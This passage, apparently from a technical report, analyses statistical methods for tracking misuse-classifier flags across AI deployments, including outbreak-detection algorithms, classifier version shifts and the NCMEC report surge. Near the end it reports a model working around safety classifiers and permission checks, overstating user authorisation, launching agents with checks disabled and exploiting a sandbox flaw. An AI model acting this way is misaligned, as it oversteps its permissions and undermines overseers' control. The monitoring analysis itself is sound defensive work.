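Overdispersion is variation beyond what independent random events would produce. Statisticians measure it with φ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) divided by the mean, which is 1 for independent rare events. In this example, φ is about 6 for the pool but only 1.03 for a single deployment, so no customer could see the problem in its own figures. A provider that ignored overdispersion and set its alarm at three times 45 would get a false alarm about one day in nine. With the correct standard deviation, the doubling of misuse that took 71 days to detect would take about 14 months. The 5% is invented, and there seems to be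 no published figure for real deployments.

### When a security firm joins

The pool's membership changes whenever the provider wins or loses a customer. If a security firm joins with 100,000 sessions a day and a flag rate of 1%, it adds 1,000 flags a day. The pool then has 3,016 flags in 2.1 million sessions, and its rate rises by about 42%, from 0.1008% to 0.1436%, though nothing has changed at any existing deployment.

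Adding a new customer can also hide a rise in flags. Suppose flags increase by 20% at all 200 deployments, to 2,419 in total, just as a large bank joins with 500,000 sessions and 50 flags. The pooled rate falls to 0.0988%, slightly below its starting value. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The provider can fix this by comparing each deployment with its own baseline before combining the results. It multiplies each deployment's sessions for the day by that deployment's usual flag rate to get an expected count. It then adds up the differences between observed and expected counts and divides the total by its standard deviation. In the second example, the 200 older deployments have 403 more flags than expected, or nine standard deviations. The provider leaves the bank out until it has enough history for its own baseline.

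This can hide misuse in a new customer's account. If an attacker opened the account, or was already inside the company when it joined, the misuse becomes part of the baseline. The provider must also avoid counting the time before a customer joined as zeros. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues faced the same problem in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, because laboratories could not identify some organisms in earlier years. They recoded the zeros at the start of each series as missing values.

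Comparing a deployment with its own baseline doesn't help if it starts handling different kinds of sessions. If each query independently has a 0.05% chance of being flagged, an agent task with 20 queries has about a 1% chance of at least one flag. A customer that moves a tenth of its sessions from single-question chats to such tasks will see the share of sessions flagged nearly triple without any misuse. The provider would need separate baselines for chats and agent tasks.

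### Learning what is normal

For decades, public health agencies have set baselines for counts. EARS, a simple method from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the past seven days. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* explains that the method allows for daily variation because its baseline covers a whole week.

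That allowance is crude for office work. If a deployment has 12 flags on each weekday and two on each weekend day, the seven-day mean is about 9 and the standard deviation nearly 5, so the threshold is about 24. Twenty flags on a Sunday would not raise an alarm, even though that is ten times the usual number. Someone who has stolen a company's key might well choose a Sunday to use it. Comparing Sundays with earlier Sundays solves this, but the provider then needs many weeks of history.

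Seven days are also too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. Allévius and Höhle calculate that the three-standard-deviation rule, which should raise a false alarm 0.135% of the time, does so 1.55% of the time when the baseline has only seven values. The threshold would have to be a little over five standard deviations to bring the rate back to 0.135%. Small counts raise the false-alarm rate further because they cannot fall below zero but can jump well above the mean. In an example where all seven past values were ones and twos, the rate was 9.53%.

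Many European agencies use the Farrington algorithm instead. According to *Supervised learning improves disease outbreak detection* (2019), Germany's Robert Koch Institute runs an improved version. The algorithm fits a curve to several years of weekly counts, allowing for season and trend. It gives less weight to past weeks that look like outbreaks, so that an old epidemic doesn't make a new one seem normal. It estimates φ from how widely the counts scatter around the curve, then calculates a limit that this week's count has only a small probability, typically 0.5%, of exceeding by chance.

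The original 1996 version used only a seven-week window from each past year and raised too many false alarms. *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (2013) presents a revision intended to reduce these while keeping the power to detect real outbreaks. The revised method uses every past week and discounts high counts less readily. One version also calculates the limit from the negative binomial distribution, which describes overdispersed counts better than the usual bell curve.

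No provider yet has several years of flags from customer-held logs, so providers would have to use short baselines and accept either high thresholds or many false alarms.

Late reports cause a separate problem. Suppose 20 of the 200 deployments are disconnected sites that all send their files on the same day each month. If the provider counts flags by arrival date, it sees about 1,800 on an ordinary day and nearly 8,000 when the files come in. Counting by session date removes the spike but leaves the latest weeks incomplete. Enki and colleagues discarded the last 26 weeks of their data to avoid this, which a provider looking for current misuse can't do. The provider could instead learn what share of flags usually arrives within a week, say 90%, and compare the first week's count with 90% of the baseline.

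### Slow rises and small deployments

The Farrington algorithm judges each week separately. As *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) points out, it does not accumulate evidence, so a modest rise can last for months without ever crossing the limit. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for such rises. Each day, the provider measures how many standard deviations the count is above its baseline, subtracts a fixed allowance for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total that cannot go below zero:

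new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + excess − allowance)

The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a set level. In a pool without shared swings, a lasting rise of one standard deviation is 45 flags a day. A simple three-standard-deviation alarm takes about 44 days on average to detect that rise. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm level of 5 takes about ten days, with no more false alarms. But the CUSUM also accumulates errors in the baseline, so it would raise an alarm just as fast if the false-positive rate drifted up by a little over 2%.

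*Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks* compared CUSUM with EARS on cases of Ross River virus, a mosquito-borne disease, in Western Australia. CUSUM was better at identifying important outbreaks, but EARS was faster for outbreaks that the methods caught within the first seven days.

A single flag can noticeably change a small deployment's rate. A clinic with three flags in 500 sessions has a rate of 0.6%, but one flag fewer would make it 0.4%. A hierarchical model treats the clinic as one of a group of similar deployments and moves its estimated rate towards the group's average, which statisticians call borrowing strength. Suppose the model gives the group's average the same weight as two flags in 2,000 sessions. The clinic's estimate becomes 5 in 2,500, or 0.2%. A hospital group with the same 0.6% rate, but based on 1,800 flags in 300,000 sessions, stays at almost exactly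 0.6%.

*A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* (Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine, 2023) extends the revised Farrington algorithm in this way and applies it to sick leave at different companies. The model estimates each company's typical level using data from all of them. AI deployments resemble companies with differing habits more than regions with differing rates of disease. However, if a small customer is under attack, the model will at first treat much of the increase in its flag rate as noise. Its results will also be misleading if the provider groups a small security firm with banks.

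### Detection rates in tests

Enki and colleagues needed data with known outbreaks to measure how well the Farrington versions work. They took weekly counts of infections in England and Wales from 1991 to 2011 and separated each disease's series into a background and its outbreaks. They then moved the outbreaks forward by one year and added them back to the background.

Across 959 diseases, the original algorithm raised false alarms in 1.63% of weeks without an outbreak and detected 57% of outbreaks. The two revised versions cut false alarms to 0.76% and 0.87% but detected only 51% and 53% of outbreaks. All three detected about half of the outbreaks that lasted a single week and more than 80% of those that lasted seven weeks or longer. Among outbreaks that all three detected, detection took less than a week on average for those shorter than ten weeks. For those of 11 weeks or more, it took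 an average of 1.3 weeks with the original and over 2.4 with the revisions.

False alarms were also more common for diseases with high counts, so a pool of 2,000 flags a day may not be more predictable than a small one.

Bédubourg and Le Strat tested 21 methods on simulated weekly counts in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (2017). The table gives results for five of them.

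| Method | False alarms, as a share of weeks without an outbreak | Outbreaks detected | Outbreaks detected in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Farrington | 1.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 56.9% | 45.5% |
| EARS (simplest version) | 6.9% | 66.3% | 57.4% |
| Bayes 3 | 11.1% | 83.4% | 71.9% |
| CUSUM | 44.0% | 80.5% | 70.5% |

Bédubourg and Le Strat concluded that no method performed well enough to monitor a large system reliably. They mostly used the software's default settings, so a carefully tuned CUSUM would probably do much better than its row in the table. About 58% of the revised Farrington alarms were real, but outbreaks occupied 6.2% of the simulated weeks. If outbreaks had occupied 1% of the weeks, only about 17% of the alarms would have been real. Most flags are false for the same reason, which is that the base rate is low.

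A provider should expect worse results than these at first. The disease systems had years of history, and their cases were mostly laboratory findings, whereas flags come from a classifier that is often wrong.

### Two thousand tests a day

Testing every deployment separately can reveal local rises that a pooled total hides. But 200 deployments with ten misuse categories each require 2,000 tests a day. At a threshold of three standard deviations, each test has a 0.135% chance of a false alarm, so the provider should expect about 2.7 false alarms a day, or nearly a thousand a year. This assumes that counts follow a bell curve. If each deployment has about ten flags a day across its ten categories, a typical count is one, and a count that averages one exceeds the threshold on 0.37% of days, which would produce about seven false alarms a day.

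One solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm among the tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% a day leaves each test a 0.0025% chance. A category that normally has one flag a day would then need eight to raise an alarm. *An Algorithm for Early Outbreak Detection in Multiple Data Streams* warns that such corrections can be extremely conservative.

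An alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual procedure sorts the day's 2,000 results from the least to the most likely to be chance. If the provider accepts that 10% of alarms will be false, the top result must have a probability below 0.005%, but if 20 results are unusual enough, the twentieth only needs a probability below 0.1%. The test therefore becomes easier to pass when many deployments look unusual on the same day. *An Improved EWMA-Based Method for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Regions* used this approach to detect an outbreak of *Salmonella* Newport in 2011.

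A provider can also test the whole pool, then each industry, then each deployment. Allévius and Höhle describe a study that used the Farrington method in this way on rabies among foxes in the German state of Hesse. It tested the state total, three administrative areas and 26 districts, and identified the districts where an outbreak occurred in March 2000. For a provider, testing the whole pool would catch rises spread thinly across deployments, and testing each deployment would catch concentrated ones.

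### Zeros and silences

All these methods assume that a deployment with no flags had nothing to flag. But the deployment may be disconnected, its classifier may have crashed, or the customer may have switched it off. If 20 of the 200 deployments stop reporting while flags at the other 180 rise by 11%, the pooled count stays at about 2,016.

A day with no flags is suspicious at a large deployment. One that averages ten flags a day should have such a day less than once in 20,000 days. But a small firm with 500 sessions a day averages half a flag a day, and about 60% of its days have none, so a broken classifier could go unnoticed for weeks.

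The provider needs a regular report from each deployment, even when there are no flags, to distinguish deployments with no flags from those that have stopped reporting. The report should state how many sessions took place and how many of them the classifier checked. No flags in 500 checked sessions is a valid measurement, while 0 checked sessions indicates a fault. If no report arrives, the provider can treat the data as missing and leave that deployment out of both the observed and the expected counts.

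Leaving silent deployments out of the pooled rate works only if their silence has nothing to do with misuse, as with a power failure. Alerts can lead to enforcement, so a customer that expects embarrassing ones has a reason to go silent and withhold them. On hardware it controls, the customer could also falsify the regular report. The flag rate among the remaining deployments would then look reassuringly low.

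When a company reports no misuse, it is hard to tell why. In the United States, for example, technology companies report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 did so in 2025. The others may have found no such material, or may not have looked for it.

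A new legal duty to report can end such silences and make a problem seem to grow suddenly. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) records 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking from online platforms in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. A US law called the REPORT Act made these reports compulsory between those years. NCMEC attributes the increase directly to the law and regards the new figure as a more realistic picture of the crime.

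The reports are also very unevenly distributed, with five companies sending more than 75% of them in 2025. If five of a provider's 200 customers each produced 15% of its flags, pooling all 200 would average out independent swings at individual customers only about as well as pooling nine customers that produced equal numbers of flags.

### The surge in AI-related reports to NCMEC

NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. In July 2025, the *New York Times* presented the 485,000 reports from the first half of that year as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how news reports and a Senate press release repeated that interpretation for six months.

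The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg investigation, showed that most of the reports came from Amazon's scans of images gathered from outside sources to train its AI models. Amazon automatically reported anything that seemed to match a database of known abuse images, and it says none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn explains that the reporting form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies ticked for new AI-generated images, text prompts and old photographs in training data alike.

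According to NCMEC's annual report, Amazon submitted more than 1.1 million reports, which contained no actionable information about offenders or victims. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that the reports were unusable. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they lacked even the image or its digital fingerprint, which made them much like the flags an AI provider receives.

Most of the reports were also wrong. Amazon later had people review all 1,098,047 reports from its training data. They confirmed 4,376, and Amazon retracted the rest. That is a precision of 0.4%, half that of the classifier in the running example. Amazon had set a low threshold for a match to avoid missing anything. NCMEC learned of the false positives only about a week before the Bloomberg investigation appeared.

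Comparing each company with its own baseline would have immediately shown that the surge came from Amazon, whose AI division went from an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000. But to explain the surge, NCMEC also needed to know what Amazon was scanning and how strict its matching was, and Amazon's staff needed to look at the images.

NCMEC's later figures suggest that Pfefferkorn went too far in concluding that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. Without Amazon's reports, roughly 400,000 remain for 2025, about six times the total for 2024. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025*, from November 2026, gives a similar total. In more than 182,000 of the remaining reports, NCMEC found that offenders had possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. Another 133,000 had too little information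 to show how AI was involved. Reports of actual misuse therefore did rise sharply alongside the false surge, though some of that rise may have come from companies looking harder.

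## How classifier updates create false trends

NCMEC's false surge came from a loose matching threshold and a decision to scan new material. An AI provider makes the same kinds of changes when it updates a classifier, so its flag count can rise or fall even though customers use the model as before.

A classifier version is one fixed combination of weights (the numbers that a classifier learns in training), thresholds and category definitions. Suppose half of the 200 deployments install a version whose false-positive rate is 0.13% instead of 0.10%. Those 100 deployments together handle a million sessions a day, so their false flags rise from about 1,000 a day to 1,300. This raises the pooled count by 15%, from 2,016 to 2,316, which is an increase of nearly seven standard deviations, while a doubling of misuse would add only 16 flags.

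Suppose a classifier update adds an average of three flags a day per customer. A provider that updates every deployment on one day will know from the date that the update caused the jump in flags. But if customers run the model on their own hardware and ten of them install the update each week for ten weeks, the total daily count climbs by 30 every week, and the graph looks like misuse spreading from customer to customer.

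An update can also hide a rise in misuse. If a better version lowers the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.08% everywhere, 400 false flags a day disappear. Misuse could then rise from 20 sessions a day to about 520 without changing the pooled count.

### Four changes that move the count

Retraining a classifier changes the score it gives each session. Some sessions rise above the threshold and others drop below it, so the total number flagged may barely change even if the two versions flag largely different sessions.

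Moving the threshold does not change the scores. A lower threshold can only add flags, so it tends to raise both sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

Redefining a category changes what the provider is counting. If a new version moves password theft from "fraud" to "offensive cyber", the cyber count rises and the fraud count falls, though the total is the same. Meta changed the list of hazards in this way across successive releases of Llama Guard, its freely available classifier. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) leaves those releases out of its main comparisons for that reason.

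The provider may also start using the same classifier to scan more material, such as images, uploaded files or more of each document. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective, a Google service that rates how offensive a text is, scored only the first 501 characters, and that its published documentation didn't mention the limit. If a provider lifted a limit like that, long documents would immediately produce more flags.

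One release can combine several of these changes. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a new underlying model, recalibrated scores, extra harm categories and support for images. A company that compared its flag totals from before and after that upgrade could not have worked out from them how much each change contributed to the difference.

### A new model under an old classifier

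Flag rates can change even when the classifier stays the same. Some classifiers are probes, which score a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) rather than the text itself. Google has used such probes in Gemini to limit misuse. When the provider replaces the language model, the same prompt produces different activations, so the probe's scores shift.

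Shire and Kim measured how much this matters for freely available models. They trained probes on one version of a model and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they swapped in a later version without changing the probe or threshold. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

Most of the large changes occurred when a model trained to follow instructions replaced a base model, which only continues a text. A provider's customers are more likely to move between two models that already follow instructions. Two of the eight comparisons of that kind showed a large change. Going from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 multiplied the false-positive rate by about 2.25. Going from the first to the second instruction-following version of Mistral 7B cut the false-positive rate by about 95% and the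 probe's sensitivity from 74% to 37%.

If the 200 deployments' false-positive rate of 0.1% also rose by a factor of 2.25, they would produce 2,500 extra false flags a day, even though the classifier version had not changed. The real effect could be larger, because false-positive rates rose by a larger factor at stricter thresholds in these tests. With a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts, the same Llama update multiplied the rate by only 1.64.

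A routine accuracy test would have missed nearly all of this. Developers often check a classifier by measuring how reliably it scores harmful prompts above harmless ones, and on that test the probes did almost as well after the updates as before. But the whole range of scores had shifted relative to the threshold. Shire and Kim could restore the intended false-positive rate by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts.

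*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) recommends retraining safety classifiers with every model update, because small artificial shifts in a model's internal representations made the classifiers it tested fail. Shire and Kim's results with real model releases suggest that changing the threshold is often enough to control false positives. Either fix changes the classifier at the same time as the model, so the provider cannot easily tell how much of a change in the flag count comes from each. A classifier that reads only text avoids this particular problem.

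### Perspective and Google Flu Trends

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017. For years, researchers used its scores, which run from 0 to 1, to compare how often language models write offensive text. Perspective's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the API's last day.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether those scores were stable. Perspective had scored about 99,000 sentence openings from web pages by September 2020, and the researchers had it score the same text again in February 2023. The number scoring above 0.5, the usual cut-off for "toxic", fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper's text gives 49%.

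Many of the changes were improvements. The score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Scores for some openings with strong profanity rose from below 0.5 to above it. On a plot of the two totals, offensive language would have appeared to halve, though much of the difference came from the classifier making fewer mistakes.

The updates also distorted comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had used Perspective to rank 37 models by the share of their outputs that were toxic. Models joined the benchmark at different times, so different versions of Perspective had scored them. The same problem arises when only half of a provider's customers have updated their classifier. HELM was only about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023. The new scores changed the rank of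 24 models, and one from OpenAI moved from 35th to 23rd place.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since slurs and coded language keep changing. But Jigsaw didn't let researchers choose a fixed version or announce every update. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to check an old score, so Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Developers of a replacement could score the same text and compare the results.

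Google Flu Trends had the opposite problem, because its model stayed nearly fixed while the service that supplied its data changed. It used the popularity of certain Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the Google Flu Trends estimates were more than double those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Between late August 2011 and the start of September 2013, they were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

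Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, attribute part of Google Flu Trends' error to changes in Google's search engine. The company reported 86 changes in June and July 2012. It began suggesting related searches in 2011, and in 2012 it began listing possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as fever. Both features could prompt healthy people to search for flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors.

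This explanation is plausible but unproven. Google never published the 45 search terms in the model, so outsiders couldn't test the explanation directly. A media panic about flu may have contributed in the 2012–13 season, though it can't explain two years of high estimates. Google had also chosen the terms from 50 million candidates to match only 1,152 data points, so some probably matched by coincidence.

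Changes to an AI product can also create false trends in its flag counts. If a coding assistant starts offering to check each program for security holes, many users will accept, and a cyber classifier will flag some of those sessions. The flag count will rise even though the classifier is the same and no user has become more malicious.

The CDC's flu counts were slower than Google Flu Trends but more reliable. Lazer and colleagues combined Google's estimates with CDC figures from a few weeks earlier and corrected for Google's recent errors, which cut the average error by about half. An AI provider has no official count of misuse, so it has to find another way to separate changes in the classifier from changes in use.

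### Version labels

The simplest precaution is to put a version label on every flag and every regular report. The provider can then compare flag rates from version 3.2 only with other rates from version 3.2, and can see that the 15% jump in the example comes entirely from deployments that installed the new version. But the provider can't tell from the label how much of a jump the update caused. If it starts a new baseline after the update, it loses the history it needs to recognise a slow rise.

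Labels can also be wrong. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes how, from 8 October 2026, Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8. The change appeared in a changelog but not in the model's responses, so software that copied the model name from its request into a report would have recorded the wrong model. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists one classifier under both a dated name, from September 2024, and a name ending in "latest". The dated name is much more useful in a report, because "latest" can refer to different classifiers in different months.

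A safer label is a hash, a short code calculated from the classifier's weights, thresholds and category definitions that changes when any of them changes. For a probe, the calculation must also include the language model whose activations it reads. The report also needs to record separately which traffic the classifier scanned.

None of this helps if customers leave the fields blank. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was redesigning its reporting system to collect more detail, but that the reports would still be only as good as the information companies chose to provide.

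### Scoring the same traffic twice

To measure an update's effect, the provider can arrange a bridging period in which the old and new versions score the same traffic. Each session is then flagged by both versions, only the old one, only the new one, or neither, and a deployment can report these four counts without revealing any text. The table shows invented counts for one day at the 100 updated deployments, alongside the Perspective results, which are calculated from the two totals and the 232 sentence openings that only the later version rated toxic.

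| | 100 deployments, one day | Perspective, 2020 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both versions | 800 | about 11,400 |
| Flagged by the old version only | 208 | about 10,300 |
| Flagged by the new version only | 508 | 232 |
| Flagged by neither | 998,484 | about 77,000 |
| Old version's total | 1,008 | 21,744 |
| New version's total | 1,308 | 11,676 |
| New total ÷ old total | 1.30 | 0.54 |

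The linking factor, shown in the last row, is 1.30. The provider can multiply the old baseline of 1,008 by this factor to get the count to expect from the new version if use hasn't changed.

The four counts also show that the provider did more than lower the threshold, which would have left the "old version only" row empty. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language-model systems safely, recommends tracking the share of requests on which consecutive versions disagree. Here they disagree on 716 sessions, almost half of those either version flagged, although the totals differ by only 300. Perspective's changes went almost entirely in one direction, as they would with a higher threshold, but the 232 exceptions show that something else changed too.

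The bridging period has to be fairly long. On a single day, the difference of 300 flags has a standard deviation of about √(208 + 508), or 27. Averaging over a week reduces this to about ten flags a day, and averaging over a month reduces it to about five. A doubling of misuse would add 16 flags a day to the whole pool, so a week is too short to correct the baseline precisely enough to detect a change that small.

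But even a precise linking factor may not apply to novel misuse. About 99% of the flags behind the factor of 1.30 are false, so it mainly reflects how the two versions treat harmless sessions. Suppose a new kind of attack later appears in 50 sessions a day at these deployments. The new version catches 40 of them, but the old one would have caught only five. If the provider divides the 40 flags by 1.30 to compare them with earlier months, it gets 31, about six times the number the old version would have caught.

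An attack that is already under way during the bridging period causes a worse error. The 35 sessions that only the new version catches raise the linking factor from 1.30 to 1.33. The provider then treats them as an effect of the update and raises its baseline to match, which removes from the trend real misuse that the better classifier found. To avoid this, someone would have to read a sample of the sessions that only one version flagged.

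Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that a single formula for converting grades between model versions can also fail when language models grade research proposals. Gemma 4 gave weak proposals lower grades than Gemma 3 did, but gave strong ones higher grades. For both Gemma and Qwen models, a conversion formula could sometimes correct the average grade. But even when they fitted the formula to all the proposals, it accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual grades changed.

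These models assign grades rather than detect misuse, so their figures don't apply to misuse classifiers. But a new misuse classifier could easily be stricter than the old one about code and more lenient about biology, and a single linking factor would then be wrong for both. The provider can calculate a separate factor for each category and industry, though a category with 30 flags a month will give only a rough estimate.

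Bridging also doubles the amount of scoring. Anthropic could run its December 2025 shadow test on traffic it processed itself, but an on-premise customer would have to give up some of its own computing power. Customers who keep their logs could instead run the new version on stored traffic.

### A fixed set of test prompts

A reference set is a fixed collection of prompts that every deployment runs through its classifier, for instance after each update. Because it contains no customer data, the provider can see exactly which prompts each version flags. Pozzobon and colleagues recommended this approach for the HELM benchmark. Its operators would rescore the same control texts whenever they added a model, and rescore all earlier models if the results changed.

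Running the set at every site can reveal a crashed classifier, a threshold that a customer has changed, or an update that failed to install. But it doesn't measure the classifier's error rates more precisely than a single run would, because correct installations of the same version will normally give the same answers.

Measuring rare errors requires a very large set of test prompts. Among 10,000 harmless prompts, the old version in the example would flag about 10 and the new one about 13. The standard error of that difference is nearly as large as the difference itself. To measure the change in the false-positive rate to within 0.005 percentage points, the provider would need almost 290,000 prompts, and they would have to resemble what customers type.

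A smaller set of borderline prompts shows more disagreement, but it doesn't represent ordinary traffic. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as the grader, the two models gave different pass/fail verdicts on 12.5% of the 48 reference cases, but on 33% of a wider collection of proposals. A provider that relied on a reference set like theirs would underestimate the effect of its update.

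Reference sets also go out of date. A set from 2024 will contain few of the long agent tasks that companies run in 2026, and none of the attacks invented since. If a set's prompts leak into a classifier's training data, the classifier may label them all correctly and still fail on similar ones. *RADE* suggests testing each update on both a permanent set, to compare versions over time, and a fresh one, to check whether the comparison still applies to current use.

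### Letting some deployments wait

When only half the deployments update, the other half can serve as a comparison group. Suppose a newly discovered software flaw raises flags by 10% everywhere in the same week as the update. The 100 deployments that waited go from 1,008 flags a day to 1,109, and the 100 that updated go from 1,008 to 1,439. Because both groups started at the same level, dividing 1,439 by 1,109 gives the effect of the new version alone, a factor of 1.30. Researchers call this a natural experiment because ordinary events created the two groups. It requires no double scoring or test prompts.

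However, this comparison works only if the two groups are alike in everything else that affects their flags. Customers who install an update immediately often have large technical teams, and they may also be the first to hand work to AI agents. If using agents raises their flags by another 10%, the comparison gives a factor of 1.43 instead of 1.30. When the remaining deployments update later, the provider will expect about 1,440 flags a day from them, though the new version produces only 1,308 on their traffic. An increase of about 130 flags a day could then go unnoticed.

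The provider can check whether the groups' flags rose and fell together in the months before the update, but this won't reveal a difference that began in the same week as the update. Randomly choosing which deployments update first is better. A cloud provider can do this, but a provider whose software runs on customers' own hardware can only offer the update in random order and hope that most customers accept it promptly. If the same package also contains a new AI model, the comparison will measure the combined effect of the new classifier and the new model.

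The experiment ends when the last deployment updates. Extending it means deliberately leaving some customers with weaker protection.

### Freezing the classifier

Many of these difficulties would disappear if the provider stopped updating its classifier, but attackers would keep looking for ways around it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercially used safety classifier whose developers retrain it in rounds as new kinds of harmful request appear. Each round uses examples from all earlier rounds so the classifier doesn't forget what it has learned.

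Freezing the classifier wouldn't fully keep the trend accurate either. As attackers learn to avoid an old classifier, it misses more misuse, so customers' behaviour appears to improve slightly when it hasn't.

A compromise is to allow only small changes. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proposes accepting an update only if the new version catches nearly as much misuse as the old one and blocks few additional harmless requests. This protects users from a bad update, but the limits would have to be extremely tight to prevent a false trend. Even if the provider allowed the false-positive rate to rise by only 0.01 percentage points, an update could add 200 false flags a day.

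Alternatively, the provider can run two classifiers permanently. It updates one as often as necessary to block or report misuse, and keeps the other frozen and uses it only for counting. The frozen classifier's counts change from month to month only when the traffic changes. Comparing how often the two classifiers disagree before and after each update shows the effect of that update.

The frozen classifier should take text as input, because a probe would depend on the language model it was attached to. The provider should also own a copy, because researchers who relied on Perspective had no way to keep it running. It would be best to freeze a classifier that has never blocked requests, since attackers can learn from refusals how to evade a classifier but get no feedback from one that only counts flags.

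Scoring every session a second time takes extra computing power, on hardware that the customer may be paying for. Scoring only a random tenth of sessions cuts the extra computation by 90% and leaves about 200 flags a day across the pool. A 10% rise in flags would still reach three standard deviations within five days. But a doubling of misuse, which takes about 71 days to detect with full scoring, would take nearly two years.

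Somebody must also decide what to do when the frozen classifier flags a session that the current one passes. With the rates in the table, this would happen about twice a day at each deployment. Nearly all of these flags would be false, but a provider that ignored them could miss a real attack. Reviewing them would give the customer about a sixth more flags to read.

The frozen classifier would eventually become too outdated to use, and the provider would have to replace it after running the old and new classifiers together for a period. Each replacement requires a new linking factor with its own error. If each factor is off by 1% in a random direction, the typical combined error after four replacements is 2%, or about 40 flags a day in the pooled count.

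## Whether a rise in flags shows that a new model enables more misuse

Flags may still rise after a provider releases a more capable AI model, even when it has corrected its counts for every classifier update. The most worrying explanation is a capability-driven shift, in which misuse grows because the new model can do things the old one could not. For example, people who gave up because the old model's attack code never ran may try again if the new model's code works, and others may join them. A provider that accepts this explanation might restrict the model, so it first needs to consider more ordinary ones.

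### Other reasons for flags to rise after a release

A new model attracts people who want to test its safeguards. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the analyst firm Forrester predicted in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the first document almost every security team shared would be a list of prompts for getting around the model's safeguards. That was only an opinion, but a small number of such people would be enough to raise the flag count. If two employees at each of the 200 deployments tried one forbidden task a day, a classifier with 80% sensitivity would raise 320 extra flags a day.

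People also use a better model for more legitimate work in sensitive fields. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing, in which a security specialist tries to break into a system with its owner's permission, though it acknowledges that this is everyday work in the profession. If a security firm uses the new model for more of its testing, the firm's flags will rise even though no one is misusing the model.

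The new model may also refuse more or fewer requests than the old one. Someone who gets a refusal may open three more sessions to reword the request, and each session can raise a flag. If the model refuses less, its answers may contain more harmful text for the classifier to flag. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. More misuse might succeed as a result, but the provider could fix that by training the model to refuse again, regardless of its capabilities.

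Finally, an AI agent can cause flags by exceeding its instructions, even when no user intends harm. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In even rarer cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses by the model), and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to read files outside it. On a bank's network, a cyber classifier could easily flag the same behaviour as an intrusion.

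If 0.01% of the two million daily sessions contained such an incident, there would be 200 a day, ten times the 20 cases of misuse. The true figure could be well below 200, or above it because one session can contain hundreds of completions. The customer should investigate these flags, but banning the user would not solve the problem. A separate category for agents that exceed their instructions would help, provided the classifier can tell them from agents following an attacker's orders.

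### Two changes at once

Before it can weigh these causes, the provider has to separate the effect of the new model from that of the classifier. Suppose it replaces both on the same day at all 200 deployments, and flags rise from 2,016 a day to 3,016. There are four possible combinations of model and classifier, but the provider has counts for only two of them:

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
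|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2,016 flags a day | Not observed |
| New model | Not observed | 3,016 flags a day |

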